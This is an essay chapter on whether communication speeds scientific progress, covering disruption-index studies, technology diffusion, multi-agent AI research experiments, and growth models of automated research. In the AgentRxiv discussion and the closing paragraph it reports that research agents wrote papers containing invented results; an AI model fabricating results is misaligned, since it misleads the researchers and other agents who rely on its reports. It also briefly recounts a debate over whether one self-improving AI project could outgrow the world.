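Scientific advances show up in productivity statistics only after a long delay, but the scientific literature can be measured directly. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using the measure of disruption later used to compare remote and local teams. Scores run from −1 to +1, and a paper's score falls when later work cites it together with the earlier work it cites. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

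In *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues traced much of the measured decline to missing data. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, no later paper can be counted as citing its predecessors, so it gets the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common among old papers. If 20% of old papers and 2% of new ones had this fault, and every other paper scored 0, the average would fall by 90%, from 0.2 to 0.02, even if science had not changed.

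Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains statistically significant when they leave such papers out, and that their critics' own regression shows this. Their reply makes it unlikely that the decline is entirely an artefact, but it gives weaker support for the decline's original size, which made the finding so striking.

Another weakness of the measure is that better access to earlier papers could lower the score without making anyone's research less original. Search engines make it easy to find and cite a paper's predecessors, and every extra reference gives later authors one more chance to cite both the paper and a predecessor. But the decline began decades before the Internet, so the Internet cannot have started it. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers rose sharply. Research productivity shows a similar pattern, in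 which far more effort produces about the same number of major advances.

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to test whether a field's size slows its progress. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on papers that are already highly cited. The list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year, and a new paper has a smaller chance of ever joining it.

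They attribute this to scarce attention. Readers faced with too many papers fall back on well-known ones, and a new idea can displace an old one only if many people notice it at about the same time. This resembles what happened in the remedy game, where the fully connected groups settled on one path and stayed there.

But large fields also tend to be old, and an old field may have a stable list of classics because its founders got the main things right. Chu and Evans found the pattern within fields as they grew, which makes differences between subjects a less likely explanation, but those fields were also ageing. Testing their explanation would require a change in the number of papers unrelated to a field's maturity, such as a sudden limit on how much each scientist could publish.

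### Faster arrival, uneven use

A network could speed up the spread of existing technology without affecting invention. Many people mean this when they say that technology is accelerating, since new products now seem to be everywhere within a few years. Woo and Magee's data on American households can be used to test whether adoption has sped up. The times below are calculated from the speeds they report.

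| Product | On the market from | Years to reach 10% of households | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 1898 | 17 | 28 |
| Dishwasher | 1912 | 50 | 85 |
| Refrigerator | 1918 | 13 | 24 |
| Videotape recorder | 1965 | 19 | 24 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 11 | 25 |

The personal computer took as long as the refrigerator to reach half of all households. Across the 18 products, those whose technology improved fastest also spread fastest. The rate of improvement explains the variation in adoption speed better than the date does, so quick adoption can result from rapid improvement as well as from better information about the product.

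The change is much clearer in the spread of technology between countries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, followed 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Better communication is an obvious possible cause, but trade, migration and foreign investment also grew over the same two centuries.

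A technology like the telephone arrives in a country when the first exchange opens, even if only one person in a thousand can make a call. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore separated when a technology arrived from how intensively it was eventually used. Over two hundred years, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. Slow arrival explains a good part of the income gap that opened in the nineteenth century, and differences in use explain why it widened in the twentieth.

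News of an invention can cross a border by cable in seconds, but using the invention widely also takes roads, electricity, trained mechanics and customers with money. As information became easier to get, lack of it became a less common cause of poverty, so further improvements in communication could close less of the remaining income gap.

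## Networks of AI systems

Each person has to learn to use a new machine individually, but engineers can copy what one AI system has learned to another, an advantage Kurzweil stressed in 2001. If slow human learning is what limits the benefit of cheap communication, networks of AI systems might speed up progress far more than the telegraph or the Internet did.

### Copied weights and written messages

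A language model, an AI that writes text and computer code, stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. Training can take months, but copying the weights is fast, and a copy works as well as the original. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights fills 54 gigabytes, and a link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in about 43 seconds. The weights are nonrival, like any other idea, but each copy needs chips to run on, and chips are rival.

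Copying a model raises the access share κ to 1 for everything it learned in training, but only among its copies. The copies have the same gaps, so a thousand of them contain no more knowledge than one. Copying also doesn't combine what different systems have learned. If developers train one copy further in chemistry and another in law, overwriting the second with the first gives them two copies of the chemistry model and erases the additional legal training.

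What a model learns while working does not enter its weights unless developers train it again. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation of AI agents, which are models that can act on their own, for example by running code. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same weights and differ only in their context, the text each has read and written. A specialist who finds an error in the data therefore has to tell the others in writing, through a message board. During training, the researchers adjusted the shared weights according to the whole organisation's results, so a method that worked well for one agent became available to all.

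Agents use computation to write messages and more to read them. If 100 agents each send a report to all the others, the network must deliver 9,900 reports. *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning* (2026) reduces this computation by limiting sharing to small groups. With groups of ten, 100 agents need 900 deliveries. Messages also lose information, because an agent has to compress everything it knows about a problem into a few paragraphs. Machines therefore avoid the burden of knowledge for what they learned in training, but new discoveries still cause something like human information overload.

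### Whether one project would pull ahead

A company can copy its own weights freely and keep them from everyone else. In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a system able to improve its own design would build each improvement on the last and advance faster than its innovations spread through sharing or copying. Hanson expected innovations to leak and projects to trade them, so that many would grow together. He also doubted that one project's superior overall design would matter as much as Yudkowsky believed.

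Yudkowsky addressed an apparent objection to his own side, that if knowledge brings increasing returns, the leading nation should pull ever further ahead. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3% because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. Where little information crossed, as between Europe and the Americas before Columbus, one side did fall far behind. An AI project that kept its discoveries to itself would be more like an isolated continent than a trading nation. Hanson takes the leakage of knowledge between nations as a reason to expect leakage between AI projects.

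The industrial era fits either view, depending on the size of the group considered. No single workshop used industry to dominate the world, but Europe as a whole came close.

A small model, which is only an illustration, can make the disagreement more precise. Suppose two projects have equal resources, and each produces new ideas in proportion to

(own ideas + s × the rival's ideas)^p

where s is the share that leaks and p measures how strongly ideas build on one another. Let p be 2, and let the leader start with 11 ideas and the follower with 9, a lead of 22%.

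| Share that leaks | Ideas available to leader and follower | Leader's yearly output compared with follower's | What happens to the 22% lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 and 9 | 49% higher | It grows |
| One third | 14 and 12.7 | 22% higher | It stays the same |
| Half | 15.5 and 14.5 | 14% higher | It shrinks |

When the projects are nearly equal, the percentage lead grows only if leakage, s, is below (p − 1)/(p + 1). At p = 1.5, the leader has to keep leakage under 20%. At p = 1, any leakage shrinks the lead, and when p is below 1, the lead shrinks even without leakage. Since p plays the same role as φ+ψ in the model of communication feedback, a runaway leader requires both secrecy and feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate.

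Recent practice supports both sides. Zarov and colleagues started from an open base model, one whose weights anyone can download, so they began with most of what another developer's training had achieved. They then published their own method. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the whole proof of a famous result about fluid flow, so competitors can use the theorem. However, the system that found the proof is internal to the company, so competitors cannot use it to try to prove others.

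### Research agents with a shared archive

AI research systems have mostly worked without each other's results. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) compares them to human scientists before preprints and open datasets, because one run's discoveries seldom reach another. Their access share is therefore low, and sharing results might bring a large gain.

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) measured the gain from letting research agents read earlier agent-written papers on their own preprint server. An automated laboratory chose an idea, tested it and wrote a paper, 40 times in a row. The aim was always to find better ways of prompting a small language model to solve 500 mathematics problems. Before each project, the laboratory read five papers from the ordinary scientific literature and five that agents had written earlier. The model's score rose from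 70.2% to 78.2%. Without access to the agents' papers, the score stopped rising after about ten papers, at just under 74%.

In this comparison the archive stored one laboratory's own work, so the result does not measure communication between laboratories. Schmidgall and Moor also ran three laboratories at once that could read each other's papers. The three laboratories averaged 78.7%, against 77.4% for three further runs of a single laboratory. So most of the benefit came from keeping a record, and reading other laboratories' work added about 1.3 points, or six or seven problems out of 500.

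Sharing saved time, as the three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers instead of 23. But they were writing at once, so this was probably about 21 papers in all, and the full experiment cost $280 instead of $92. Some of the papers also contained invented results, which can mislead every laboratory that reads them in a shared archive, and the researchers had to check code and output by hand before they trusted a score.

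### When communication between agents pays

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, giving both the same total computation. Across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. The difference varied greatly between tasks, as the results for five of them show.

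| Task | Isolated agents | Agents that all talk to each other | Agents under a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repair | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −42% | −50% |

(Each figure compares the team's average score with a single agent's.)

Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could study a company's official filings while another looked at its operations. They did not do as well at planning. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that everyone could already see, so the team used its limited computation on messages.

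The comparison between isolated and communicating agents is more useful for measuring the effect of communication than the comparison with a single agent. The communicating agents did better in all five rows, but the test put the isolated agents at a disadvantage because the software joined their answers together instead of choosing the best one.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by crediting isolated agents with their best result. The agents played 25 unfamiliar computer games and had to work out the rules themselves. Five communicating agents solved a game in 8.0% of trials, while at least one of five isolated agents did so in 2.2%. Matching the team would have taken 33 isolated agents and nearly five times as much generated text. In one game, none of 64 agents working alone succeeded, but teams of five succeeded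 65% of the time.

Three communicating agents matched 13 isolated ones. As teams grew from three to five members, the equivalent number of isolated agents rose with roughly the 1.8th power of team size, as though λ in the idea production function were 1.8. This is close to Metcalfe's rule, but the estimate uses only two team sizes, and most of the gain came from a few games.

In a second task, agents used messages to build on each other's ideas. Three agents wrote programs to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most neighbours, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. Another read only a message describing the idea, not the code, and wrote a version fast enough to use. The third extended the rule to the walls of the box. The best team scored 0.945, against 0.883 for the best agent working alone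 and a previous record of 0.894. Park and colleagues ran 20 teams of three and 60 single agents, so the teams' advantage did not come from having more attempts.

Isolated agents were ahead early in the games, before the benefits of coordinating outweighed the effort for the teams. When Park and colleagues cut each team member's moves to a fifth, a team of five did worse than one agent with the same total number of moves. Communicating also worked no better than making separate attempts on a set of computing tasks where agents could not reliably tell which partial solution was better. These conditions matter for research, where a project often cannot be scored until it is finished.

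More computation can replace some communication. Zarov and colleagues found that a single agent allowed to produce as much text as their organisation recovered about four fifths of the organisation's gain, but took about three times as long. Better models can also replace communication. Park and colleagues note that the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeds easily on the games that defeated most of their teams. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task. A network's advantage on any given problem may therefore be temporary, though better models will also attempt harder problems.

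### Small teams and large ones

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of organizing 100 agents on 12 tasks, which ranged from speeding up graphics chips to formal mathematics. They divided the agents into ten separate teams of ten, let them work for 12 hours, and kept the best result. On ten of the tasks, this result beat the best from 100 isolated agents. On the four tasks where they also tried a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%.

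Their explanation is statistical. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of N attempts averages

mean + standard deviation × a_N

where a_N is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100. On one task, isolated agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. A single team of 100 is only one attempt and gains nothing from luck. It would have to be much better on average, but enlarging a team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its average score on all four tasks.

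This matches the result of the remedy game, in which partly separated groups of people kept more variety than fully connected ones. It also suggests that a λ above 1 occurs only in small teams. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports that communicating swarms outperformed isolated agents in a search for quantum materials with larger energy gaps. But in one of the two models searched, swarms of 5, 18 and 48 agents reached best scores of 16.3, 15.6 and 16.1.

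Better organisation might raise the limit on useful team size. Park and colleagues told each agent to begin with a different approach and to keep some variation of its own when it adopted another agent's method. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) gave agents specialised research roles, and in all seven comparisons they wrote faster programs than agents that only shared results. But Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse when one agent assigned the work, so it is unclear how much direction helps.

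*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that even well-organised teams of communicating agents reached a plateau, as agents working separately did. Another 30 proposals from each agent improved the result by only 1.4%. On one task, a team whose agents periodically discarded their earlier sessions finished 15% ahead of agents working separately. The agents' own past work was partly holding them back, and more messages would not fix that.

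### Large discoveries without a comparison group

The most impressive work by AI networks has come from much larger teams. OpenAI's proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time even when the flow starts out smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls it a massive result that has drawn some controversy. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents took 88 hours. One agent would need a century to work the same 880,000 hours.

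The AI company Anthropic used dozens of agents to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected that project to take years.

The Fermat agents coordinated through a shared tree of mathematical statements, which DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. Each statement is linked to the others its proof depends on. An agent could take on any open statement and use whatever other agents had proved without reading their proofs, because a computer had already checked them. This removes much of the effort of absorbing others' work.

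The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, so fewer than 3% went unused. This low rate of waste excludes failed attempts and theorems that two agents tried to prove at the same time.

Neither project had a comparison group. To isolate the effect of communication, OpenAI would have had to give the same problem and the same computation to 10,000 agents that could not exchange results, and perhaps to 1,000 separate teams of ten. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the proof resulted from a stronger model, the amount of computation or the messages. In the Fermat project, the agents had to share some results because later theorems depend on earlier ones, but they may not have needed a live network. A daily list of finished theorems might have been enough.

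Smaller studies can mislead in the same way if the systems they compare have different budgets. *AutoScientists* (2026) compares a full system of cooperating agents with a version in which the agents could not communicate or see each other's results. The full system got a better result, but it ran 71 experiments and the isolated agents ran 50.

### Automated research and explosive growth

In Jones's model, even a large gain from communication between agents would raise the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate. Suppose sharing made every AI researcher 6.6 times as productive, the largest ratio Park and colleagues found. With 1−φ at 3, technology would end up 88% higher than otherwise.

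Automation could do more because it lets the number of researchers depend on technology. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that AI could restore the kind of feedback between population and ideas that Kremer modelled, which broke down around 1880 as richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can replace human workers in both production and research, an economy could use its output to build more AI researchers. Davidson defined explosive growth as world economic growth of more than 30% a year and considered it plausible by 2100, but far from certain.

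The idea production function gives a simple condition. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With R proportional to A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(λ+φ)

Growth accelerates if λ+φ is above 1, or equivalently if

r = λ/(1−φ) > 1

The ratio r is how many times technology eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. With λ at 1 and 1−φ at 3, the rough figure for the American economy, r is only a third and growth slows. With 1−φ at 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, r is 5. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on how quickly improvements in AI software get harder to find, which cannot be inferred from the figures for other technologies.

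Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) extend this reasoning to a network of sectors in which research in one raises productivity in others, and automation can make growth explosive. As an illustration, not taken from their calibration, suppose r is 0.6 for AI software and 0.6 for chips. Neither sector could sustain acceleration alone, because doubling research effort would bring only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as many AI researchers. But better software and better chips multiply each other's effect, so together they bring 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as many. Growth accelerates because this exceeds the original doubling, as it does whenever the two values of r add up to more than 1.

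The condition for accelerating growth is stricter if people still do part of the research. Suppose the number of human researchers is fixed and each doubling of AI researchers adds only f doublings of total research effort, where f is the automated share. The sum of the two r values, multiplied by f, then has to exceed 1. In the example, this happens when more than about 83% of research is automated. Automating 80% gives 0.96 and growth eventually slows, while automating 90% gives 1.08 and growth accelerates.

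Here a connection between sectors can determine whether growth accelerates. But the connection is as much trade as communication, because software developers benefit from better chips by buying them, without learning how engineers designed them. Faster messages between the software and chip industries would not change the threshold for acceleration.

Delays affect the form explosive growth could take. Suppose every improvement takes a year to reach the researchers who build on it. This year's progress then depends on last year's stock of ideas, which is finite, so the stock cannot become infinite at any date. Growth is roughly double exponential instead of hyperbolic, and a longer delay makes it slower. Developers can share new software within minutes, but a better chip design is of no use until a factory can make the chip.

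### Limits from computation and experiments

The projected explosion also requires enough chips to run all the copies. Once every available chip is busy, copying the weights again adds no researchers. Experiments set a similar limit outside mathematics. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes agents that each control a physical robot and copy one another's successful training recipes. Adding robots greatly shortened the search for a reliable recipe, but testing ten ideas at once took ten robots. Drug trials and crop seasons are even harder to speed up, because patients and plants take time to respond.

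Davidson considered several such objections, including that some tasks resist automation and that no part of the economy has grown explosively so far. Davidson also cites a survey in which all the economists thought it 90% likely that world growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey did not mention advanced AI as a possible cause of faster growth, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if research became fully automated.

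Experiments slow AI research itself more when their results are slow or expensive to get. In another of Park and colleagues' tests, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. They reduced it to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human version and 3,160 for the best version by an agent working alone. An agent can measure such a small program almost immediately, but testing a new way to train a large model may require an expensive training run.

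Checking other agents' results also takes computation. When agents write formal proofs, a computer can reject a false one before anyone builds on it, but agents that run experiments would have to repeat one another's work to catch invented results like those in Schmidgall and Moor's archive. Repeating experiments would use up the computation that sharing was supposed to save.
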